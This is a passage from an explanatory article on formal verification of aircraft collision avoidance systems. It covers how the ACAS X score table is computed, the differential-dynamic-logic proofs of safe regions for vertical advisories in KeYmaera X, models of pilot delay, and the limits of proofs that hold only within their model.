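# Formal verification of aircraft collision avoidance in ACAS X and DAIDALUS

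## Aircraft collision avoidance and what a formal proof about it covers

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks the traffic around an aircraft and, when a collision threatens, tells the pilot how to avoid it. Airliners today carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded a successor family, ACAS X, and NASA has written a related program for unmanned aircraft, DAIDALUS, which gives guidance earlier in an encounter. Researchers have applied formal verification to both. They describe the system and the motion of the aircraft mathematically, then prove that some property holds in every case the description allows. A computer program checks the proof.

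### The last layer of separation

The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organization, describes two layers of protection that come before collision avoidance. First, planners design the airspace and limit the flow of traffic so that most conflicts never arise. For example, eastbound and westbound flights cruise at different altitudes. Air traffic controllers then separate the aircraft that still come near each other, normally by three to five miles horizontally or 1,000 ft vertically. Collision avoidance matters only when both layers have failed, and it acts mainly in the final minute before a possible impact. Engineers call the aircraft that carries the system the ownship and the aircraft it must avoid the intruder.

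The usual measure of failure for collision avoidance systems is the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft are less than 500 ft apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 ft apart vertically. This means the intruder must never enter a region shaped like a hockey puck around the ownship, with a radius of 500 ft and a half-height of 100 ft. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the chance that an NMAC ends in an impact below one in ten. The definition is convenient because it doesn't depend on the shapes and sizes of the aircraft, so a simulation or a proof can treat each aircraft as a point.

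### TCAS and its rules

Collisions over the Grand Canyon in 1956, San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the US Congress to require an onboard system that works independently of air traffic control. By 2007 more than 25,000 aircraft had TCAS. Once a second, a TCAS unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates their range, bearing and altitude from the replies. It then follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes these rules in simplified form.

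The unit extends both flight paths in straight lines and computes the time to the closest point of approach. If a collision looks possible within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the pilot hears "traffic, traffic". At 15 to 35 seconds, the unit issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb". To choose the direction, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to respond and then a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity. It chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest approach, then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that still gives enough separation. In Kuchar and Drumm's example, the ownship is descending at 1,000 ft/min and needs 400 ft of separation, and slowing the descent to 500 ft/min is sufficient. If the intruder were 100 ft higher, the advisory would be "don't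 descend", and if it were 200 ft higher, the advisory would be "climb". TCAS never advises a turn, because its bearing measurements are too coarse to determine whether left or right would be better.

Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold if one aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold if both do and both crews respond. But its rules rely on a single prediction of what everyone will do, and that prediction was wrong over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS advised a Tupolev 154 to climb and a Boeing 757 to descend. The Tupolev's crew obeyed a controller who had told them to descend, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, and 71 people died. Reversing the Boeing's advisory would have prevented the collision, but under the rules of the time TCAS did not reverse an advisory while two aircraft climbed or descended together within 100 ft of each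 other. Engineers later added a rule for that situation.

The other difficulty with TCAS was false alarms. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no risk of collision. About half of the advisories recorded in the United States over several years concerned aircraft deliberately flying 500 ft apart vertically in good visibility. According to the FAA's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (2014), a new system was needed because TCAS, although it worked as intended, alerted during many safe operations. Adjusting the TCAS rules was difficult because changing one could shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that nobody could readily predict, and even small changes needed long analysis.

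### How engineers compute the ACAS X score table

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a table that gives a score to each possible advisory in each situation. The software recommends the advisory with the best score. Engineers write a model of encounters and a list of penalties, and a computer calculates the scores from them.

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard way to describe a sequence of decisions under chance. For vertical advice, its state consists of five quantities:

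- the altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship, $h$
- the vertical rate of the ownship
- the vertical rate of the intruder
- the previous advisory
- the time $\tau$ until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

The variable $\tau$ represents all horizontal motion, because a climb or descent hardly affects it and every further variable would multiply the size of the table. The engineers lay a grid over the continuous quantities, and the table stores scores only at the grid points, or cut-points. Kochenderfer and colleagues mention up to 10 million states.

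The actions are the advisories. CL1500 means "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", DNC means "do not climb", and clear of conflict (COC) requires no maneuver. After each action, the intruder accelerates up or down at random, with a Gaussian distribution centered on zero, and the pilot responds after a random delay. An NMAC carries a very large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory each carries a small one, so the system issues or changes an advisory only when the reduced risk of an NMAC outweighs the penalty.

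The computation, dynamic programming, starts at the moment of possible collision and works backward. At $\tau = 0$ the scores are obvious: heavily negative inside the NMAC volume and zero elsewhere. One step earlier, the computer takes each state $s$ and each action $a$ and averages over the states $s'$ that might follow:

$$Q_{\tau}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_{\tau-1}(s',a')$$

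Here $R$ is the penalty for the action itself (zero or negative), $P$ is the probability of reaching $s'$, and the maximum is taken because the system will again choose its best action at the next step. Once that column of the table is complete, the computer moves one step further back and repeats the calculation. This procedure accounts for every possible course of the encounter without listing any of them. There are more possible courses than particles in the universe, but in 2012 the calculation took about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of roughly 300 MB.

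A simplified version of the table recommends waiting when the intruder is at nearly the same altitude and some time remains before a potential collision, because a few seconds later it will be clearer which aircraft will end up higher. No one had put this behavior in by hand, and Kochenderfer and colleagues write that it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

In flight, the state almost never falls exactly on a cut-point, so the software interpolates between neighboring ones. The exact state is also uncertain, so the tracking software supplies a weighted set of possible states, and ACAS X averages the scores over them. It then applies online costs, which are further penalties for requirements that are hard to build into the MDP. Some discourage descent advisories near the ground. Others heavily penalize an advisory that is incompatible with the one the intruder's own system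 has chosen. The advisory the pilot hears therefore depends on both the table and these later adjustments, and a proof about the table alone does not cover the adjustments.

In the designers' early simulations, the new logic had a risk ratio (the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it) of 0.0480, compared with 0.0896 for TCAS, and it issued 40% fewer alerts. But on approaches to parallel runways it issued 38% more advisories than TCAS, which the designers attributed to their model not representing such approaches. The table is therefore optimal only on average, and only for the model and penalties used to compute it. A high score for an advisory means that the expected penalties are low but does not guarantee that no NMAC can follow, which is why a separate proof is useful.

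### ACAS Xa, ACAS Xu and DAIDALUS

The proofs concern three systems with different jobs.

| | ACAS Xa | ACAS Xu | DAIDALUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Airliners and other large crewed aircraft | Unmanned aircraft | Unmanned aircraft |
| Purpose | Prevent an NMAC | Prevent an NMAC | Stay well clear |
| Guidance | Vertical rates | Vertical rates, turn rates or both | Ranges of heading, speed, vertical speed and altitude |
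| RTCA standard | DO-385A | DO-386 | DO-365 and DO-365A |

RTCA is the US body that publishes minimum operational performance standards (MOPS), the documents that specify what avionics of a given kind must do.

ACAS Xa is the direct successor to TCAS and uses the same set of vertical advisories. In the European Union, large aeroplanes have been allowed to carry it instead of the latest TCAS version since March 2025, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025). In April 2025, however, EUROCONTROL still could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe. Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, noted that no manufacturer had yet applied for US certification.

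Many unmanned aircraft cannot climb as fast as an airliner, so ACAS Xu has gentler vertical advisories and compensates with turns. Its horizontal table uses a separate state, which consists of the range and bearing of the intruder, the relative heading, the two speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The ACAS X family also includes ACAS sXu for small drones, ACAS Xr for helicopters and ACAS Xo, an optional addition to Xa for operations such as closely spaced parallel approaches.

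DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) is meant to keep an unmanned aircraft well clear of traffic. RTCA defines this separation by thresholds of distance and time, and it is larger than the NMAC volume. If the aircraft stays well clear, a collision avoidance system does not need to act. A drone's remote pilot needs software for this because they cannot look out of the window to judge whether another aircraft is too near, as an airliner's pilot can. DAIDALUS is not part of the ACAS X family and has no score table. Instead, it computes maneuver bands, which show which headings, speeds, vertical speeds and altitudes would lead to a conflict and which would not. According to NASA, the core algorithms have a formal specification and proofs in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a program that checks mathematical proofs written by people.

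### A model of motion, a controller and a requirement

To prove anything about such a system, one has to specify how the aircraft may move, what the controller does, and what must never happen. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) specified these for the vertical advisories of ACAS X as follows.

**Motion.** The intruder's vertical rate and its horizontal velocity relative to the ownship stay constant. The ownship may change its vertical rate at any time, up to a maximum acceleration that is usually half of gravity. After an initial advisory, its pilot starts to comply within five seconds and then accelerates toward the advised rate at a quarter of gravity or more.

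The **controller** may issue any advisory that passes a stated mathematical test. It is a simplified stand-in for ACAS X, whose table is too large to go into the proof directly. Other researchers have used a neural network or the DAIDALUS algorithm itself as the controller.

The requirement for ACAS X is that the aircraft are always more than 500 ft apart horizontally or more than 100 ft apart vertically. For DAIDALUS, it is that they remain well clear.

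A theorem then establishes that if an encounter begins in a situation that meets a certain condition, and the aircraft and controller behave as described, the requirement holds from then on. It holds at every moment and for every acceleration the pilot might choose within the limits, which covers infinitely many encounters. Simulation cannot cover them all. Katz and colleagues point out that if an NMAC has a probability of one in a billion, engineers must simulate billions of encounters just to estimate that probability reliably.

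A proof about a model is model-relative, meaning that it covers the real system only to the extent that real aircraft, pilots and software do what the model permits. The model does not include an intruder that levels off halfway through the encounter or a pilot who takes eight seconds to react. In either case the aircraft may well pass at a safe distance, but the proof is no reason to think so. Jeannin and colleagues write that their restrictions on the flight paths make the verification possible but weaken the overall guarantee.

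A model that allows the intruder more maneuvers covers more real flights, but fewer starting situations then pass the test. If the intruder may do anything at all, hardly any situation near it is provably safe. The MDP behind the score table is an extreme case because its Gaussian distribution gives even a violent maneuver some tiny probability. In that model one can calculate how likely an NMAC is, but one can almost never prove that there will be none. The proof and the table therefore use different models of the intruder, and when they disagree about an advisory, it takes further work to find out whether the table is wrong or the two models merely differ.

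### A head-on encounter that is already too close

Better engineering could not remove the condition on the starting situation. For example, two airliners in level flight at the same altitude, 4,000 ft apart and heading straight for each other at 450 knots each, close at about 1,519 ft per second. The horizontal distance falls to 500 ft in 2.3 seconds, and by then they need 100 ft of vertical separation.

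Give the ownship every advantage: the pilot reacts instantly and pulls up with half of gravity, 16.1 ft/s², the usual maximum in Jeannin and colleagues' model. The height gained is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 16.1 \times 2.3^2 \approx 43 \text{ ft.}$$

If the intruder dives just as hard at the same instant, the gap is about 85 ft, which is still an NMAC. Turning with the same acceleration doesn't help, because a turn must open up 500 ft in that time. With the model's five-second delay for a real pilot, the aircraft have met or passed before anyone touches the controls.

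The score table reflects the same physics. In the simplified version that Kochenderfer and colleagues plot, pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. With less than five seconds left, the best action is not to alert, because an advisory would incur a small penalty and the pilot would respond too late for it to help.

Aircraft can get into such a position without any error in the avoidance logic. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy flew toward each other at the same altitude over Brazil. Both had TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder was not working, so neither crew received an advisory. The aircraft collided, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. A theorem about which advisory to choose does not apply to an intruder that the system has not detected. Even if the intruder had appeared on the display in the last two seconds before the collision, no advisory could have been relied on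 to prevent an NMAC. Jeannin and colleagues therefore try to identify the positions and speeds from which a given advisory, if the pilot follows it, is certain to prevent an NMAC, rather than to prove that ACAS X prevents every one.

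## Proving when a vertical advisory is safe

An advisory's safe region is the set of positions and speeds from which it is certain to work. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues derived a formula for this region and proved it correct in a theorem prover, a proof-checking program like PVS. Jeannin and colleagues later published a longer version and moved part of the proof to a newer prover. The formula is true or false for a given advisory and the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. It uses neither probabilities nor the score table, so it can serve as an independent check on the table.

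### Hybrid programs and their logic

An aircraft moves continuously, while its advisory changes at single moments. A hybrid program describes both. It resembles an ordinary computer program, except that one of its instructions is to follow a differential equation for a while. It has these parts:

- $x := e$ gives the variable $x$ the value $e$, and $x := *$ gives it any value at all.
- $?Q$ tests the condition $Q$ and discards the run if $Q$ is false.
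- $\alpha;\beta$ runs $\alpha$ and then $\beta$.
- $\alpha \cup \beta$ runs either $\alpha$ or $\beta$.
- $\alpha^*$ repeats $\alpha$ any number of times, possibly zero.
- $\{x' = f(x)\ \&\ Q\}$ follows the differential equation for any length of time, as long as $Q$ stays true.

The model deliberately leaves several choices open. Nobody can predict exactly when a pilot will pull up, so the model allows it to happen at any time. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, recommends leaving choices open even for the controller, whose workings the engineers know, because full detail can make a model harder to analyze without making it more useful.

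Differential dynamic logic (dL) is used to state properties of such programs. The formula $[\alpha]P$ is true if $P$ holds after every run of $\alpha$. A safety claim usually has the form $A \rightarrow [\alpha]P$, which means that if $A$ holds at the start, $P$ holds after every run. Since a differential equation may stop at any moment, if $P$ holds after every run, it also holds at every moment along the way.

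A proof in dL takes the program apart until only arithmetic remains. Platzer (2024), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*, demonstrates this with a car at position $x$ and speed $v$ that must not pass the point $m$. The car brakes at one of two rates. One axiom splits the claim into two, one for each rate. Another axiom replaces the differential equation with its solution. For the braking rate $b$, this leaves

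$$\forall t \ge 0:\quad x + vt - \tfrac{b}{2}t^2 \le m.$$

This statement no longer contains a program, but it still concerns infinitely many times $t$. Quantifier elimination turns such a statement into an equivalent one without "for all" or "there exists". For a car moving forward, the result is $v^2 \le 2b(m-x)$, which means the stopping distance must fit within the remaining road. The procedure works for every formula built from polynomials over the real numbers, so in principle a computer can settle any question of this kind. In practice, the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists", which affected the verification of ACAS X.

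### The encounter as a hybrid program

In Jeannin and colleagues' simplest model, two aircraft fly straight at each other and the pilot responds at once. The horizontal distance $r$ shrinks at a constant rate $r_v$ and becomes negative once the aircraft have passed each other. The intruder is at height $h$ relative to the ownship, and $v$ is the ownship's vertical velocity. All vertical speeds are relative to the intruder, so the model needs no separate variable for an intruder's steady climb. The NMAC volume has radius $r_p$ (500 ft) and half-height $h_p$ (100 ft).

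An advisory consists of a target vertical rate $v_{lo}$ and a sign $w$. If $w$ is $+1$, the pilot must fly at the target rate or higher, and if $w$ is $-1$, at the target rate or lower. A third quantity, $a_{lo}$, is the weakest acceleration with which the pilot may comply. For a level intruder, some of the advisories look like this:

| Advisory | Meaning | $w$ | $v_{lo}$ (ft/min) | $a_{lo}$ | Pilot responds within |
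|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNC | Do not climb | −1 | 0 | $g/4$ | 5 s |
| DND | Do not descend | +1 | 0 | $g/4$ | 5 s |
| DND1000 | Do not descend faster than 1,000 ft/min | +1 | −1,000 | $g/4$ | 5 s |
| CL1500 | Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | +1 | +1,500 | $g/4$ | 5 s |
| SCL2500 | Strengthen the climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | +1 | +2,500 | $g/3$ | 3 s |

Sixteen advisories fit this scheme. COC has no target rate, so it must be treated separately. An advisory to level off between several intruders does not fit either, and the proofs do not cover it.

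The safety claim for the simplest model is the following dL formula, where $L$ stands for the test that defines the safe region. The formula omits one command that only records the advisory for display.

$$
\begin{aligned}
1\quad & r_p \ge 0 \wedge h_p > 0 \wedge r_v \ge 0 \wedge a_{lo} > 0 \wedge (w=-1 \vee w=1) \wedge L \;\rightarrow\\
2\quad & \big[\big(\,(?\mathit{true} \;\cup\; (w:=-1 \cup w:=1);\ v_{lo}:=*;\ ?L\,);\\
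3\quad & \quad a := *;\\
4\quad & \quad \{r'=-r_v,\ h'=-v,\ v'=a \ \ \&\ \ wv \ge wv_{lo} \vee wa \ge a_{lo}\}\\
5\quad & \big)^*\big]\ \big(|r|>r_p \vee |h|>h_p\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

**Line 1** contains the starting conditions. Most of them only fix the signs of constants. The important one, $L$, requires the intruder to already be in the safe region of the current advisory.

**Line 2** models the collision avoidance system, which can either keep the current advisory or pick a direction and any target rate for a new one. If it picks a new advisory, the run continues only if that advisory passes $L$. The test $?\mathit{true}$ always succeeds, so the system can keep the current advisory even when no new one would pass. The model does not specify which passing advisory the system should choose, so the theorem applies to any collision avoidance logic whose advisories all pass.

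**Line 3** is the pilot, who may choose any vertical acceleration, without limit.

**Line 4** describes the motion, and the condition after "&" requires the pilot to comply with the advisory. For a climb advisory, the ownship must either have reached the target rate already or be accelerating upward at $a_{lo}$ or more. If the pilot chooses an acceleration that violates this condition, the motion cannot start and dL discards the run. The theorem therefore does not cover pilots who ignore the advisory.

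**Line 5** closes the loop and gives the requirement that there is no NMAC. In each round, the system may change the advisory and the pilot may change the acceleration. There can be any number of rounds, each lasting any length of time.

Proving something about a loop requires an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after each round, and implies the requirement. Here the invariant is the test $L$. It holds at the start by line 1, and line 2 admits a new advisory only if it passes $L$. The remaining step is to show that $L$ stays true while the aircraft move, which requires the definition of $L$.

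### The worst flight that an advisory permits

Suppose the ownship is descending when its pilot receives CL1500. The pilot who complies least will accelerate upward at exactly $a_{lo}$, reach the target rate, and then climb at exactly that rate. Jeannin and colleagues call this the nominal trajectory. In a frame of reference that moves with the intruder, the ownship's position $(r_n, h_n)$ after $t$ seconds is

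$$
(r_n,h_n)=
\begin{cases}
\left(r_v t,\ \frac{a_{lo}}{2}t^2+vt\right) & \text{if } 0\le t<\frac{v_{lo}-v}{a_{lo}}\\[4pt]
\left(r_v t,\ v_{lo}t-\frac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}}\right) & \text{afterwards.}
\end{cases}
$$

The first part is a parabola and the second a straight line. Every other pilot who complies flies on or above this path. An intruder is therefore safe if, at every point of the path, it is either outside the NMAC volume horizontally or below it:

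$$L_{impl}:\quad \forall t\,\forall r_n\,\forall h_n\ \big((r_n,h_n)\text{ on the path at time } t \ \rightarrow\ |r-r_n|>r_p \ \vee\ h-h_n<-h_p\big).$$

This implicit formula describes the safe region through the path, without giving the region's boundary directly. An intruder above the path does not satisfy the formula, however high it is, unless the aircraft never come within 500 ft horizontally from then on. This is because CL1500 sets a minimum climb rate but no maximum, so the pilot could reach any altitude above the path. For advisories with $w=-1$, the same construction applies with up and down reversed.

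$L_{impl}$ stays true during the motion because, after a few seconds of compliance, the ownship is at least as high as the nominal trajectory at that moment, and its vertical speed is at least as great. If the pilot does only the minimum from then on, the new path lies on or above the old one, so an intruder that was safely below the old path is also safely below the new one. At $t=0$, the formula requires the intruder to be outside the NMAC volume now, as line 5 requires. KeYmaera X, the prover for dL, accepted the full version of this argument as a proof of the safety claim.

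The proof represents all its quantities as symbols, so the theorem would still apply if a new version of ACAS X changed the NMAC radius, the minimum acceleration or the target rates. This is one reason to use a theorem prover. The main alternative is reachability analysis, which calculates numerically where a system can go. According to Platzer, such calculations usually have to start from small regions and stop after a fixed time.

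### The same region without quantifiers

The implicit formula is easy to understand but awkward to evaluate, because it quantifies over every time $t$. To compare the safe regions with the score table, a computer has to evaluate the formula at each cut-point, and eliminating the quantifiers anew each time would be too slow. In theory a computer could eliminate them once, symbolically, and reuse the result, but Jeannin and colleagues judged that no existing algorithm could do this in a reasonable time. Such algorithms also tend to produce very large formulas that are hard to read. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the boundary by hand from the geometry.

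Their explicit formula has several pieces, and the reason is simple. The intruder is within 500 ft horizontally from time $t_1=(r-r_p)/r_v$ until time $t_2=(r+r_p)/r_v$ (or from now, if the aircraft are already that close). It is safe if it stays more than 100 ft below the lowest point that the nominal trajectory reaches in that interval. If the ownship is descending when the climb advisory arrives, there are four possibilities:

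| Nominal trajectory between $t_1$ and $t_2$ | Lowest at | Intruder is safe if $h$ is less than |
|---|---|---|
| Still descending | $t_2$ | $\frac{a_{lo}}{2}t_2^2+vt_2-h_p$ |
| Passes its lowest point | the lowest point | $-\frac{v^2}{2a_{lo}}-h_p$ |
| Climbing, and still on the parabola at $t_1$ | $t_1$ | $\frac{a_{lo}}{2}t_1^2+vt_1-h_p$ |
| On the straight line from $t_1$ on | $t_1$ | $v_{lo}t_1-\frac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a_{lo}}-h_p$ |

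Two more pieces cover advisories such as DND1000, which let the ownship keep descending, so its lowest point is always at $t_2$.

For example, take a level intruder 10,000 ft ahead, with the aircraft closing at 500 ft/s. The ownship is also level and receives CL1500, which is 25 ft/s. The pilot responds immediately with $g/4$, about 8.04 ft/s². The horizontal distance falls to 500 ft after $t_1 = 9{,}500/500 = 19$ seconds. The ownship reaches its target rate after about three seconds, so the last row of the table applies:

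$$25\times 19-\frac{25^2}{2\times 8.04}-100 \;=\; 475-38.9-100\;\approx\;336\text{ ft.}$$

CL1500 is safe if the intruder is less than about 336 ft above the ownship. If the intruder is 400 ft above, a pilot who climbs exactly as advised will be 36 ft above the intruder when the horizontal distance reaches 500 ft, which is an NMAC.

People make mistakes when they derive piecewise formulas by hand. A wrong sign in one row of the explicit formula would not affect the theorem about the implicit formula, but the comparison with the score table would then use an unverified test. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved in KeYmaera X that the two formulas are equivalent under the sign conditions of line 1, so the safety claim also holds with the explicit formula in place of $L$.

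They had first tried to prove safety directly from the explicit formula, but found it much harder because each piece applies only within certain limits, and an intruder can pass from one piece to the next as the aircraft move. With the implicit formula, they only had to show that one path lies above another.

### A pilot who reacts late

The second model gives the pilot time to react. When the system issues an advisory, a clock counts down from $\delta$ seconds. Until it reaches zero, the pilot need not comply and may even accelerate in the wrong direction, up to a limit $a_d$. After that, the compliance condition applies as before. A second clock ensures that the system re-evaluates its advisory at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, which is one second for ACAS X.

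The worst flight now begins with a parabola that curves opposite to the advised direction. If the advisory is to climb, the pilot accelerates downward at $a_d$ for the full $\delta$ seconds. The old nominal trajectory then begins from a lower altitude and with a higher rate of descent. Jeannin and colleagues again write the safe region for this flight in both forms and prove that they are equivalent. The explicit formula has three more pieces, which cover an intruder that comes close during the delay.

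The effect on the example is large. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, use $g/3$ for the adverse acceleration, about 10.7 ft/s². With a delay of five seconds, the ownship loses 134 ft before the pilot complies, and by then it is descending at 53.6 ft/s, or about 3,200 ft/min. The intruder is 7,500 ft away, so 14 seconds remain until the horizontal distance is 500 ft. Much of that time goes into stopping the descent. The limit for the intruder's altitude becomes

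$$25\times 14-\frac{(25+53.6)^2}{2\times 8.04}-134.1-100 \;=\; 350-384.3-134.1-100\;\approx\;-268\text{ ft.}$$

The intruder must now be more than 268 ft below the ownship for CL1500 to pass. The delay itself accounts for only a small part of the change, as one can see by varying the pilot's behavior in the same encounter:

| Pilot's behavior before complying with CL1500 | Ownship's altitude after 19 s | CL1500 is safe if the intruder is |
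|---|---|---|
| Complies at once | 436 ft higher | less than 336 ft above |
| Flies level for 5 s | 311 ft higher | less than 211 ft above |
| Accelerates downward at $g/3$ for 5 s | 168 ft lower | more than 268 ft below |
| Accelerates downward at $g/2$ for 5 s | 542 ft lower | more than 642 ft below |

A five-second delay leaves the aircraft 125 ft lower than an immediate response would. If the pilot might also dive during the delay, the aircraft could be another 479 ft lower at $g/3$, or 853 ft at $g/2$, the model's usual maximum. Few pilots will respond to a "climb" advisory by diving for five seconds, but one who has just begun a descent may continue it for a moment, and a proof has to assume some limit on that descent.

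The consequences are most severe for an intruder at the same altitude. At a distance of 10,000 ft, CL1500 is provably safe only if the intruder is at least 268 ft below, and by symmetry the corresponding descend advisory requires at least 268 ft above, so neither can be proved safe. For CL1500 to be provably safe, the intruder would have to be more than about 15,400 ft away, almost 31 seconds before the aircraft meet. With an immediate response, about 3,300 ft would be enough.

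The same model also covers COC. When the system shows COC, the pilot may do anything within the acceleration limit, so COC cannot prevent an NMAC by itself. Jeannin and colleagues therefore count COC as safe if some advisory would remain safe after one more second of delay, since ACAS X can issue an advisory every second. The proof relies on the system issuing that advisory, or another that counts as safe, when the second is over.

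### Encounters that are not head-on

The analysis so far assumes that the aircraft fly straight at each other. In most encounters they approach at an angle, so the intruder's horizontal position takes two coordinates to describe. Jeannin and colleagues show that one coordinate is enough if neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed.

Seen from above and from the ownship, the intruder then moves along a straight line. Let $n$ be the distance at which this line passes the ownship, and $s$ the distance that the intruder still has to travel to the nearest point. By Pythagoras, $r^2=s^2+n^2$. While the intruder moves, $s$ shrinks at the constant rate $r_v$ and $n$ does not change. The horizontal distance is greater than 500 ft exactly when

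$$s^2 > 500^2-n^2.$$

If $n$ is greater than 500 ft, this is always true, and no NMAC can happen whatever the aircraft do vertically. Otherwise the encounter is equivalent to a head-on encounter with $s$ in place of $r$ and a radius of $\sqrt{500^2-n^2}$ in place of 500 ft. For example, an intruder that will pass 300 ft to one side crosses a narrower part of the NMAC volume, so the head-on formula applies with a radius of 400 ft.

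The older prover KeYmaera checked that the two horizontal conditions remain equivalent throughout the motion. The text of the article then combines this result with the head-on theorems to cover the three-dimensional encounter. This argument is short and uses elementary geometry, but it fails as soon as one of the aircraft turns, because $n$ then changes.

### Advisories that fail the test

The theorems show that the test is sufficient, meaning that no NMAC will occur if every advisory passes and the aircraft behave as in the model. Jeannin and colleagues did not prove that the test is necessary, so an NMAC may or may not follow when an advisory fails.

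They give an example in which the test is stricter than even the model requires. Two aircraft are moving apart and exactly 500 ft from each other horizontally, with the intruder well above the ownship. A climb advisory fails the test because the formula makes no exception for an intruder directly above the edge of the NMAC volume. But the ownship could cause an NMAC only by reaching the intruder's altitude instantly, which would take infinite acceleration.

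Such cases seem to be rare, because the model permits the nominal trajectory and every steeper climb. When an advisory fails, some pilot in the model can therefore usually comply with it and still have an NMAC. The more serious concern is that no real pilot might fly that way. With the intruder 10,000 ft ahead at the same altitude, CL1500 fails because of a pilot who dives at $g/3$ for five seconds. A pilot who stays level for those five seconds and then climbs as advised will pass more than 300 ft above the intruder.

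The test also assumes that the pilot might follow each advisory forever, so it rejects a mild early advisory even if ACAS X would strengthen or reverse it well before the aircraft meet. Jeannin and colleagues later added a weaker test for such advisories and called those that pass "safeable".

### What the provers checked and what Mathematica decided

Jeannin and colleagues did all the proofs for the 2015 version in KeYmaera. For the longer version, they used its successor, KeYmaera X, then still under development, to prove the safety theorem for an immediate response, the equivalence of its implicit and explicit formulas, and the theorem with the explicit formula. They report proving the theorems about the delayed response and the reduction to a head-on encounter in the older KeYmaera.

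KeYmaera X is designed so that its correctness depends on as little code as possible, a core that Platzer puts at under 2,000 lines. The core contains the axioms of dL and a mechanism for applying them. The search for proofs happens outside the core, so an error there can make a proof attempt fail but cannot turn a false claim into a theorem. Researchers have also verified the soundness of the dL calculus in two other provers, Isabelle/HOL and Coq.

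But the core relies on outside software for arithmetic. The axioms reduce claims about programs and differential equations to statements about real numbers, and for the ACAS X proofs, Mathematica, a commercial mathematics program, decided those statements by quantifier elimination. An error in Mathematica could therefore lead KeYmaera X to accept a false theorem. The statements had up to 18 variables, too many for Mathematica to handle without help, and Jeannin and colleagues report that most of their effort went into simplifying the arithmetic.

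In principle, one can avoid this trust. KeYmaera X can check some answers itself if a solver supplies a certificate made of polynomials, but according to Platzer this works only for problems of medium difficulty. The older KeYmaera can also use a procedure that produces a proof along with its answer, but this is practical only for problems with few variables. *A Verified Decision Procedure for Univariate Real Arithmetic with the BKR Algorithm* (2021) notes that the standard general method for quantifier elimination is so complicated that nobody had yet fully verified it in a theorem prover. The paper itself verifies a method for formulas with a single variable. *Approximate Axiomatization for Differentially-Defined Functions* (2025) cites a first complete algorithm for Isabelle/HOL. Even a verified algorithm might not be able to handle 18 variables.

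An error in Mathematica could have affected these particular statements, but the result seems more likely to mislead when an intruder levels off, which the model rules out and which is much more common than such an error. The explicit formula is based on simple geometry, and readers can check it by hand for individual encounters, as in the example above.

### Exchanging one formula for the other inside a proof

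The implicit and explicit formulas are equivalent only under the sign conditions of line 1, such as $r_v \ge 0$. The replacement rule of dL requires formulas that are equivalent in every state, so Jeannin and colleagues could not use it to replace the implicit formula with the explicit one. They had to carry the safety theorem over from one model to the other by hand.

In *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (May 2026), Prebet and Platzer used this model to demonstrate a better method. It uses an extension of dL that adds statements of the form $\alpha \le \beta$. Such a statement says that program $\alpha$ refines program $\beta$, meaning that $\beta$ can reach every state that $\alpha$ can reach. So if $\beta$ never leads to an NMAC, neither does $\alpha$.

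Here $\beta$ is the model with the implicit test and $\alpha$ is the same model with the explicit test. Prebet and Platzer need the refinement to hold only at the test, which they show by proving that the sign conditions are true whenever the program reaches it. This is easy because the program never changes the constants and only sets $w$ to $+1$ or $-1$. KeYmaera X then automatically extends the result from the test to the whole program. The new proof uses 16 tactics, which are commands that each carry out a series of proof steps, compared with more than 200 in the earlier proof.

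The theorem is unchanged and still covers only the model with an immediate response. The saving would help anyone who wants to rewrite the test again, perhaps so that it runs faster on an aircraft's computer. It would not help with a more realistic model of the encounter, because the method can directly carry a safety proof over only to a program that adds no behavior to the old one. Letting the intruder change its vertical rate adds behavior, so it requires a new safety proof.

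## Advisories that can be corrected later, and intruders that maneuver

When Jeannin and colleagues showed their first results to the engineers developing ACAS X, the engineers objected that the test was too strict because it assumes the pilot might follow each advisory forever. Early in an encounter, ACAS X usually shows COC or a mild advisory such as DNC to avoid disturbing the pilot needlessly, and issues a stronger one only if the threat persists. Many of these early advisories failed the test, and the engineers regarded the failures as false alarms.

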